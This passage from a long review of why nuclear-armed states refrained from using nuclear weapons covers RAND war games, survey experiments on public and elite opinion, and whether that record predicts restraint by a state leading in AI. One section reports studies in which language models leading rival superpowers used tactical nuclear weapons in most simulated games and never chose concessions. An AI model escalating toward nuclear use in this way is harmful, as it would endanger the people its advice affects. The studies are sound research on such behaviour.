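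RAND's social scientists thought this ridiculous and designed their own version, which they played four times in 1955 and 1956. The players were mostly regional specialists, joined in the last round by three senior State Department officials. They could make any move the referees considered plausible, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced deaths, famines and riots that no government controlled. No player used nuclear weapons in any of the four games. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that the players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". Some who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

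Emery found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game. He thinks the players in the social scientists' game were still making a moral choice, because its realism engaged their emotions, but that the technical language of nuclear strategy gave them no respectable way to say so. He argues that if fear of retaliation had been the only restraint, both groups would have held back.

But the two games differed in much more than realism. The mathematicians used a table to set the damage from a hydrogen bomb. In one set of cases, an attacker destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise, the figures fell to 30 and 15 per cent. Only the highest level of attack, at 60 and 40 per cent, did the same damage whoever struck first. These rules seem to have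 rewarded a surprise attack by weakening the reply. Players might have fired early for that reason, whatever they felt about using the bomb.

The social scientists' instructions, by contrast, favored restraint. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, and by 1955 those governments had a record of not using nuclear weapons. The American team was freer to experiment. Emery grants that players who held back could have done so out of self-interest, and that this may even be the more plausible reason.

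Emery's comparison therefore does not show that moral feeling stopped anyone, but it does make the lack of moral talk in Pauly's records weaker evidence against the taboo. Emery also has some other evidence that strategists kept such feelings to themselves. One RAND analyst, Jim Lipp, nearly threw up and asked to leave the project after calculating that a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best circumstances. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied weapons scientists at an American laboratory in the 1980s and 1990s, found that they thought about the ethics of their work privately, each convinced that his colleagues did not. Scientists are not presidents' advisers, but if war game players kept their moral concerns private in the same way, the records would look much like the ones Pauly read.

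### Games between language models

Researchers can now run crisis games without human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, lead rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

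Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. It crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

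The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne gave every action a number, hidden from the models, and counted anything from 450 upwards as crossing the threshold for tactical use. A threat of strategic attack is numbered 850, although Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game in which a model only made that threat would seem to count as nuclear use, but it is non-use by the definition used here.

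Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. GPT-5.2 tried to confine strikes to military targets but never expressed horror at the strikes. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that survivorship bias makes the human record look more reassuring than it should.

In a second and quite different study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (released in August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked every question five times with the answers in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

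In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, ranging from 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States.

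The answers also varied between attempts. When a model was given the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option on one attempt and a non-nuclear one on another.

Jensen and colleagues describe the rarity of nuclear use as consistent with the taboo, while Payne treats his results as a challenge to it. Much of the gap in their results comes from what they counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different model versions, the deadlines and the way a crisis builds up over many turns. Payne's games also had a winner and a loser, as a formal contest does. Human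 players in the mathematicians' games at RAND also resorted to hydrogen bombs.

### Why the models cannot explain human restraint

These studies are useful for anyone thinking of asking a language model for advice in a crisis. But Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that the studies contain data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They think a war game is meant to draw out human judgement under pressure, which is why the discussion afterwards matters so much.

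The models used nuclear weapons freely, but their lack of fear is only one possible explanation, so the games don't show that fear held Kennedy and Khrushchev back. The models also had no voters, no allies they would meet again, no memory of Hiroshima and no soldiers' families to face. Any of these differences could explain the result, and so could the wording of the scenario. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

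Models also learn from texts that give a skewed picture of nuclear decisions. Panda and Reddie note that writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve and has little about how to accept defeat. Governments' public threats, which are also in the training data, overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model would have learned more from Dulles's press conferences than from his private complaint about "weapons we cannot use".

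The same objection applies when a model's output rejects a nuclear strike as immoral. The output may repeat what people have written about nuclear weapons, including explanations of why leaders did not use them. If so, it is not independent evidence that those explanations are correct.

A human baseline would help, but Jensen and colleagues have none. They recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. If officials and models made similar choices in many scenarios, researchers could use models to find the scenarios most worth testing on people. Researchers would still have to ask those people why they held back, since a model's choice can match an official's but have different causes.

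## Surveys, experiments and the public opinion explanation

Some officials in Pauly's war games worried about what allies, voters and their peers would think of a nuclear strike. The games can't show whether those people would have objected, so researchers have turned to surveys. Many are survey experiments, in which participants read slightly different versions of the same story and researchers compare their answers to see which details matter.

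The public opinion explanation makes three claims that need separate evidence: that the public opposes nuclear use, that leaders believe it does, and that this belief changes their decisions. A survey of the public can test only the first claim. Historians need records from the time to learn what past leaders believed. Researchers need either those records or experiments on officials to learn whether the belief affected decisions.

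The public opinion explanation could be true even if the public had no objection to nuclear use, because a president who wrongly expected an outcry would still hold back. But restraint that depended on this mistake would be fragile, since one convincing poll could end it. Widespread public horror would not explain restraint if presidents never heard of it or didn't care.

Scholars disagree about how much the public and officials object to nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) calls one side "nuclear norm optimists", who argue that support for nuclear use is low in both groups. Most of the survey evidence against the optimists comes from the United States.

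### What Americans say they would accept

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino had about 750 Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The president could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the story.

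When the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear one. The share grew as the conventional strike became less reliable, and reached about half when the conventional strike had a 45 per cent chance of success. In that version, about three-quarters said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike.

Most people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when doing so had no disadvantage, which suggests some aversion to the weapons themselves. But many gave up that preference when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Those who still refused may have thought nuclear use wrong whatever its advantages, but people who opposed it mostly said they feared setting a precedent.

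Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) gave Americans a harder choice, modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, as Preble (2017) describes it in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, at a cost of about 20,000 more American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills two million, or a conventional attack that kills 100,000.

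Participants preferred bombing to invasion except when it would kill two million people. Yet close to 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the president ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 or two million. Approval matters more than preference for the public opinion explanation, because a president who fears punishment by voters needs to know how they would react after a strike. These answers suggest that a majority would have accepted a strike that killed two million people, even though most would not have chosen it.

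Approval in a survey may still be a poor guide to a president's political risk. The participants had not seen photographs of the dead or heard from angry allies, and the 40 per cent who disapproved might have felt much more strongly than the 60 per cent who approved. Preble also points out that Iran is the aggressor in the scenario, and that nine in ten Americans viewed Iran unfavourably in a 2013 Gallup survey. Some participants explained their answers in openly vengeful terms. People might react differently to a strike on a country they disliked less, or to one in a war their own government had started.

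Americans have since been able to judge a real war with Iran. YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 most disapproved of President Trump's handling of Iran and had no consensus on how to end the conflict. Participants in the experiments had to accept that the enemy had attacked first and that bombing would end the fighting. A president fighting a war whose purpose voters already doubt could not count on the approval that Sagan and Valentino measured.

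### How the choice of question changes the answer

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran part of the Iran experiment with different wording. They concluded in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that Americans take the laws of war more seriously than the original results suggested.

Carpenter later worked on a YouGov survey of 1,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, which had a quite different result. UMass Amherst reports that 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Active-duty troops and veterans gave the same answer as other respondents.

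This does not necessarily contradict the Iran experiment. People can believe that a law should forbid something and still want their government to do it in an emergency. The question about the law also did not mention American soldiers whom a strike would save. It therefore measures general support for a rule, while the Iran experiment measures whether people would abandon the rule to save American soldiers. A president considering a strike would care more about the second measure, though critics would certainly remind voters of the rule.

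The reasons people give also depend on the question. In a 2024 survey, Americans most often chose environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians as the most important reasons never to use nuclear weapons. Opponents of a nuclear strike in *Atomic Aversion* had mainly cited precedent, but the scenario specified the same civilian death toll for the nuclear and conventional strikes, which gave participants less reason to mention civilians. So neither survey can establish whether moral objections or concern about precedent matters more to the public in general.

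Changing the list of options can matter as much as changing the wording. In another version of the Iran experiment, Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic deal that would have ended the war. Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader and escape prosecution. Preble reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent chose a nuclear strike killing 100,000 people, leaving less than a fifth for the invasion. The deal reduced support for the strike, but those who still chose the strike cannot have been motivated only by saving American troops, because the deal would have saved the troops too.

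Preble called for researchers to test other versions of the scenario. Slovic and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveying 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued. In one version they gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war.

When participants were given no troop figure, about one in seven chose a nuclear strike. When told that 40,000 troops would otherwise die, 50 per cent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 35.9 per cent chose one that would kill two million. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 troops, even though the United States would probably win the war without one.

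Support for bombing depended on more than the number of lives it would save. A strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 attracted less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although each saved 8,000 troops. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, a psychological model in which each additional death has less emotional effect as the total grows.

They argue that support rising with troop losses counts against a prohibition strong enough to be called a "taboo". That seems right for the public as a whole, but the averages may combine people who would never use nuclear weapons with people who have no particular objection to them. About 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war, and half the participants still refused to use the bomb when 40,000 American lives were at stake. In their written comments, participants mentioned the wrongness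 of killing civilians, the anger of other countries and the danger of making others feel free to use the weapons. These reasons correspond to the taboo, opinion and precedent explanations.

Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues offered everyone both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. The table shows how the longer list affected the answers of people who had first seen only one strike.

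| Strike they saw at first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike from the longer list | Chose the strike killing 100,000 from the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% |
| Kills 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% |

Among those who had first seen the larger strike, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Some may have switched simply because the strike was smaller, but the death toll they had considered first evidently also affected what they found acceptable. People who started with the larger strike chose the smaller one more often than people who saw the smaller one first, even though everyone ended up with the same list.

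If officials react similarly, the order and range of the options presented to a president could affect the decision. Historians could look for this effect in lists such as the Joint Chiefs' five options for Vietnam in February 1969. The effect would be a reason for restraint, or for its absence, that none of the five explanations includes.

The same experiments also suggest that a president who worries mainly about losing his own supporters might face more or less trouble over a nuclear strike depending on his party. Support for the smaller strike, when it was the only one offered, was 43.5 per cent among Republicans and 20.6 per cent among Democrats. Most of this gap came from attitudes to punishment, which Slovic and colleagues measured with questions about topics such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among the most punitive participants, support was about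 47 per cent in both parties.

### Arguments that survive a reply

In a real crisis, voters would hear politicians and experts argue about a nuclear strike, but participants in most experiments read a single story and answer alone. Sagan and Valentino tried to correct for this in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025) by pairing arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it. They looked for arguments that people found new, relevant and still persuasive after a reply, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford.

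Most arguments had limited effects, which counterarguments largely cancelled. The exception was the warning that American use might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This warning significantly reduced support for nuclear use, even after participants had read the counterarguments. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

This is good evidence that concern about precedent can change voters' minds, but weaker evidence that morality matters less to them. An experiment of this kind measures what an argument adds to what people already think. Someone who has believed since school that nuclear weapons are horrific will not change his answer when he reads that they are, even if that belief is his main reason for opposing their use. The argument from precedent may have had more effect partly because fewer people had already thought of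 it.

Officials may also have different reasons from the public for not using nuclear weapons. Precedent, the argument that moved voters most, came up in only one of Pauly's 26 games. *Atomic Aversion* and *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* therefore support the precedent explanation only for public attitudes. Those attitudes would help explain a president's restraint if he shared them or thought he had to respect them.

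### Officials compared with the public

*Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021), the introduction to a forum of scholars on both sides of the debate, raises the question of whether public attitudes are a meaningful test of the taboo. Tannenwald's evidence was about people in government. If they had absorbed the taboo and voters had not, surveys of voters would not detect it.

Several studies have found that officials and voters differ on nuclear use. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on senior American military officers and strategists, after it. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use than the public. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*,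 found a substantial gap between members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Britain. IGCC's *What Europeans Think About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* found substantial but complicated differences between the two groups in Europe, where neither was enthusiastic about nuclear use.

Logan attributes the American gap to how much people know and care about nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about them, or considered them a more important issue, answered more like the officers. This might also help explain why officials in the Cold War games were more cautious than Stanford students. But it doesn't show why they were cautious, since a well-informed person may know more about retaliation, the weapons' military limits or what happened to people in Hiroshima. One hint comes from the 2024 survey that UMass Amherst reports, in which Americans with military training were more likely than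 others to mention the risk of retaliation and of weakening the norm against nuclear use, and less likely to mention mass starvation or burns and radiation.

The gap is a problem for the simplest form of the opinion explanation. If an officer opposes a strike that many voters would accept, he is not holding back because voters object. He might still worry about allies, or wrongly assume that voters share his reluctance. Officials often talk mostly to other officials, so they could easily make this mistake, but these studies did not test for it. Researchers could do so by asking officials to estimate how many voters would support a particular strike, then asking voters whether they would support it.

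### Do officials follow opinion?

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether public opinion affects officials' views. They surveyed members of the British parliament, and British and American government employees in policy jobs. Different participants read about different levels of public support for a nuclear strike, so any systematic difference between their answers should be due to what they read.

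*Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes the three scenarios. In one, Iran attacks with chemical weapons and the participant's own country considers a nuclear response, a choice similar to the one President Bush considered before the Gulf War. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear strike were significantly more likely to endorse one themselves and to expect their country to carry it out.

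In another scenario, North Korea has already used a nuclear weapon. Public support made British government employees more willing to retaliate, but had no statistically significant effect on their American counterparts or on British parliamentarians. In the last scenario, participants judged a conflict between India and Pakistan as outsiders. All the groups found India's nuclear threats more believable when the Indian public strongly supported a strike.

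DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* is an interview with one of the researchers by Oxford University's politics department. Sukin suggests that once someone has broken the taboo, strategy and military doctrine may matter more than public opinion. That is plausible, but when a study of a small group finds no effect, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 parliamentarians read that the public supports retaliation and 55 per cent of them endorse it, while 50 others read that the public opposes it and 40 per cent endorse it. With groups this small, chance typically produces differences of about 10 percentage points, so researchers would normally require a gap of about 20 before calling it significant. They would therefore report the 15-point gap as no significant effect, even though public opinion might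 have changed the minds of several parliamentarians.

The result for Iran is the best evidence so far that beliefs about public opinion can change officials' views on using nuclear weapons first. Archives can rarely provide such evidence, because a historian cannot rerun a meeting with public opinion reversed. But the experiment shows less clearly why officials responded. According to the public opinion explanation, leaders fear punishment by voters, whom government employees do not face. The officials may have thought that a democracy should follow its citizens, or taken public support as a sign that a strike was more justified than it looked. They may also have been predicting what their elected superiors would want.

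Survey participants also face no consequences for their answers, whereas a president would be responsible for the deaths. He might discount a favourable poll because he expected opinion to turn once people saw the effects of the attack. None of the participants had to make that judgement, and none was a head of government. The experiment shows that opinion can influence the people who advise leaders or approve their policies, but it does not show how much opinion would influence the person giving the order.

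### What today's surveys can say about 1953 and 1968

Attitudes to nuclear weapons have changed a great deal since the decisions that scholars most want to explain. Preble cites two surveys, seventy years apart, that asked Americans about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Opinion | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It was right to drop both bombs | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| The United States should have used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
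| It should have demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| It should not have used any atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

In 1945, three-quarters of Americans endorsed the bombings or wanted more, compared with less than a third in 2015. Researchers who had only the later survey might conclude that Truman had defied public opinion. The Iran experiment also dates from 2015, so a public that had become much more critical of Hiroshima was still willing to approve a similar attack. Regret about a past attack evidently does not predict how people would respond to a new one.

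Attitudes can also change much faster. A follow-up survey, also described by UMass Amherst, found that Americans' support for limits on nuclear launches shifted significantly between July 2024 and the year after President Trump returned to office. But Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* found that Russians' support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries remained stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite their leaders' threats. Because opinion changes at such different rates, researchers cannot infer what Americans thought in 1953 or 1968 from today's answers.

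Present surveys might still reveal general tendencies that also existed then, such as greater support for a strike when more of a country's own troops are at risk. More than 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War and about 58,000 in Vietnam, which roughly matches or exceeds the number in the most extreme version of the Iran experiment. If voters reacted then as they do now, a large minority, and perhaps a majority, might have accepted nuclear use if they expected it to end either war. But neither enemy had attacked the United States itself, and no adviser could promise that a bomb would end the fighting.

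In 1964 George Ball expected pressure at home to use the bomb, which supports the same conclusion. His expectation is also better evidence of what Johnson's government believed about voters than any survey from 2024.

Foreign opinion is a more plausible restraint in these wars because officials mentioned it so often, but experiments on Americans cannot measure how Europeans or Asians would have judged an American strike. Americans are more likely to find nuclear use unacceptable by an adversary than by their own government, so people in other countries may well have judged an American strike more harshly than Americans would have.

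Leaders may also help create the public opinion that later constrains them, as Johnson may have done by praising the years without a nuclear attack. Americans' present reluctance may result partly from decades of presidents holding back and saying they were right to do so. If so, that reluctance cannot explain why the earliest of those presidents held back.

Leaders acted on what they believed about opinion, so the most useful evidence is what they read and heard. For Eisenhower, that includes polls, embassy reports on how allied governments would react, and summaries of the foreign press. The State Department's survey of European attitudes in February 1951 is the right kind of document, but we can't infer from its existence that Truman read it or that it affected Ridgway's orders two months later. A note in the margin, a request for more figures or a change of plan soon after a report arrived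 would be much better evidence of influence.

Johnson's failure to ask his senior advisers about voters' views is hard to interpret, partly because he may have feared that the question would leak, as news of the planning for Khe Sanh did. Historians could check his files for reports on public opinion from the weeks of the siege that mentioned nuclear weapons and reached him before he telephoned Wheeler.

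## How far the nuclear record supports forecasts of restraint with AI

People who disagree about why leaders held back also disagree about what leaders will do next, even in forecasts about nuclear weapons alone. The United States, Russia and China are investing in smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons. Crews can set the American B61-12 bomb to explode with a force of 0.3 to 50 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb, and its guided tail may bring it within five metres of the target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used existing long-range missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used precision weapons.

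Larkin and Goddard say that nobody knows how such weapons will affect non-use, because five mechanisms may have produced restraint and each leads to its own prediction.

Deterrence combines two of the mechanisms, the harm retaliation would cause and the credibility of the threat to retaliate. If leaders held back because they feared catastrophic nuclear retaliation, smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely, since a limited strike might provoke only a limited response. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision could make the weapons more usable.

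If leaders held back because they believed the other side's threats, smaller weapons make nuclear use less likely. An enemy might doubt that Washington would destroy a city in response to one small strike, but readily believe it would fire a small weapon back. This prediction weakens if the weapons become accurate enough to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

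If a taboo against nuclear weapons restrained leaders, greater precision should make little difference, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear. But if leaders were following a rule against killing civilians, a weapon that kills very few civilians removes the objection and makes use more likely.

Norm contestation, or arguing over which norm applies, does not predict a fixed outcome. Campaigners have long condemned nuclear weapons as indiscriminate. Supporters can answer that precise ones are not, and that using one might kill fewer people than a conventional campaign. When Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied by calling for more accurate weapons. Drones had a similar effect on the norm against assassination, since they let governments defend "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared bystanders.

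The same 81 years can therefore support a forecast of more nuclear use, less use or no change. History helps only a little in choosing between these forecasts, because most of the strikes leaders considered would have killed many civilians, risked terrible retaliation and broken the taboo all at once. Khe Sanh is a partial exception. Few civilians lived nearby and Johnson still objected, so concern for civilians was probably not his main reason. In the survey experiments, however, support for bombing Iran fell when the death toll rose from 100,000 to two million.

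### What researchers take from the nuclear analogy

Forecasts about AI apply the nuclear record to circumstances much further from those that produced it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many are about how to control AI, including whether the world needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Few bear directly on whether a state with a commanding lead would show restraint.

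The closest historical parallel in the review is the Baruch Plan, the American offer after 1945 to give up the atomic monopoly. An international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, see this as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up such an advantage. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also argue that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. If so, the treaty is evidence for deterrence but offers little evidence of what a state does when it has nothing to fear.

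Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software with uses across the whole economy and private companies build it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it offers concepts and warnings about failed policies, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. One borrowed concept is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage the others' AI facilities to deter them from seeking dominance.

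This defence of the analogy is fair for those purposes, but a forecast of restraint does depend on the two cases being similar, because it assumes that whatever held back nuclear-armed states will also be present when a state leads in AI.

### What each explanation would need

Restraint means more in the AI case than in the nuclear one. A state can threaten to use nuclear weapons without using them, but AI restraint, as defined here, means not using an advantage to coerce, attack or dominate others. By that standard nuclear-armed states have a poor record, since the first Bush administration was still hinting at nuclear retaliation against Iraq in 1991. Even if the analogy were perfect, we should expect a state to refrain from attacking with AI but to threaten to do so whenever it found that useful.

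In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the most extreme advantage, which they call a decisive strategic advantage: a state could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They ask whether the United States would then threaten other countries' survival, so a government could meet their standard of restraint and still spy on its rivals or bully them over trade.

| Explanation | What it needs in order to apply to AI | Does the condition hold in late 2026? |
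|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A rival that can retaliate and would | Yes for threats to a nuclear-armed state's survival, doubtful for small or hidden attacks |
| Utility | AI advantages that achieve little | No |
| Taboo | A line that everyone recognises | Not yet |
| Opinion | Use that others can see and want to punish | Only for open attacks |
| Precedent | A leader that expects rivals to catch up whatever it does | Uncertain |

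Of the explanations for nuclear restraint, deterrence applies best to forecasts about AI. To escape deterrence by a nuclear power, a state would have to stop nearly every weapon that could be launched in reply, so that the likely harm from retaliation was no longer disastrous. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, because many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore probably keep its ability to retaliate.

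Whether a nuclear-armed state would retaliate depends on the attack. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but hardly believable when someone has stolen its trade secrets or shut down a port for a few hours. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be in roughly the position Argentina was in when it fought Britain in 1982, except that Argentina may have been protected by the difficulty of using nuclear weapons precisely, and these states would not have that protection.

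The utility explanation predicts little restraint with AI. In Korea and Vietnam, planners struggled to find targets worth a nuclear weapon. But a state ahead in AI could design new weapons, break into computer networks or run influence campaigns, and scale each operation to its purpose. The Pentagon evidently expects to find uses, since its AI office made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to four American AI companies in 2025.

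A state may leave a useful weapon unused because something else works better. Patell and Guest suggest that a country far ahead might gain more by outgrowing its rivals than by ruling them as a tyrant. This seems plausible, but such restraint would end if growth slowed or a rival began to catch up.

A taboo needs people to agree on what it forbids. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) explains that nuclear norms developed in the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories of Hiroshima kept reminding people that these weapons were different. AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, and people may find it harder to agree on what to forbid because the same system could help one official write a speech and another attack a power grid.

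Governments could still rule out particular acts, such as using AI to disable another country's nuclear forces. Several of the arms control proposals in Hatz's review focus on narrow, well-defined capabilities for this reason. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. That would create a rule, but a rule becomes a taboo only if people come to find breaking it repugnant. Judging by the arguments over precision weapons, that might be hard to achieve with AI, because an attack that paralysed an army without killing anyone would be much easier to defend as humane than any nuclear strike.

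Opinion restrains a leader only if people learn what he did and want to punish him for it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain. They also expect other governments to lose much of their leverage over a state that no longer needs them. During the Korean War, allied opinion mattered to Eisenhower partly because he wanted allied troops and the allies expected to be the next battleground. A state that could win with software from its own territory would have less reason to consult its allies.

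The precedent explanation depends on what the leading state expects of its rivals. Johnson had reason to worry about the example he set because the Soviet Union was already heavily armed. A state that expected to stay ahead permanently would have no such reason. Ord, whose work is also covered in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He infers that rivals in AI would stay close behind. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI could instead grow much larger.

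A leader that expects rivals to catch up can also become more aggressive. If it can use its advantage to stop them, it has a motive to act before the advantage disappears. Concern for precedent restrains a leader only if it thinks others will get the same capability whatever it does.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would hold back, but they do not predict that it would. Convincing them matters because a rival that expects to lose its independence might start a war while it still can. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. A loss that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And a government's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power, because its leaders change their minds or voters replace them.

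They model the problem as a game. A leading state is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive and gains an amount V. It can make a promise, and loses m if it breaks it. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If the rival stays at peace, the leader obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

The table shows what the leader gains or loses if V is 100, m is 30 and c is 20. The numbers are invented.

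| Type of leader | Makes the promise and keeps it | Makes the promise and breaks it | Rival attacks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0 | −30 | −20 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Both types of leader would certainly make the promise, since it might prevent a war, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the rival learns nothing from it. The aggressive leader would later break it unless the penalty for doing so were at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 100 here. Spending money up front to prove good intentions doesn't help either, because the money is gone whatever the state does later.

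The game also suggests why a long record of restraint may be a weak guide to the future. An aggressive state that cannot yet win behaves like a restrained one. American caution when Moscow could retaliate is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would do if no country could retaliate.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what it faces. Suppose the rival puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of war at 20. It then does better to stay at peace as long as it thinks the chance of domination is below one in five. If it thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States will get one, and an even chance that the United States would then abuse it, the combined chance is one in eight. The rival therefore stays at peace even though no promise is fully believable, and modest reassurance could help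 keep the peace.

They also describe ways to change the leader's incentives directly. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. If it ever did, the arrangement would be better evidence of future restraint than anything in the nuclear record, because the United States could still lose the chips for breaking its word even after the balance of power had changed.

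### When nobody can see whether a state held back

People disagree about why nuclear-armed states held back, but nobody doubts that they did, because a nuclear explosion in war would be impossible to miss. The use of an AI advantage may leave no visible sign, so outsiders may not know whether there was any restraint to explain.

In codebreaking, for example, a state can copy another country's encrypted messages today, store them, and read them years later on its own computers. The victim still has its messages and sees no sign of damage. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said adversaries were already collecting data this way in the hope that AI breakthroughs would let them decrypt it.

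American law provides for covert actions, which the government never intends to acknowledge. A president must normally notify the intelligence committees of Congress before one begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight members, and he can sometimes delay even that. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep the rest of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

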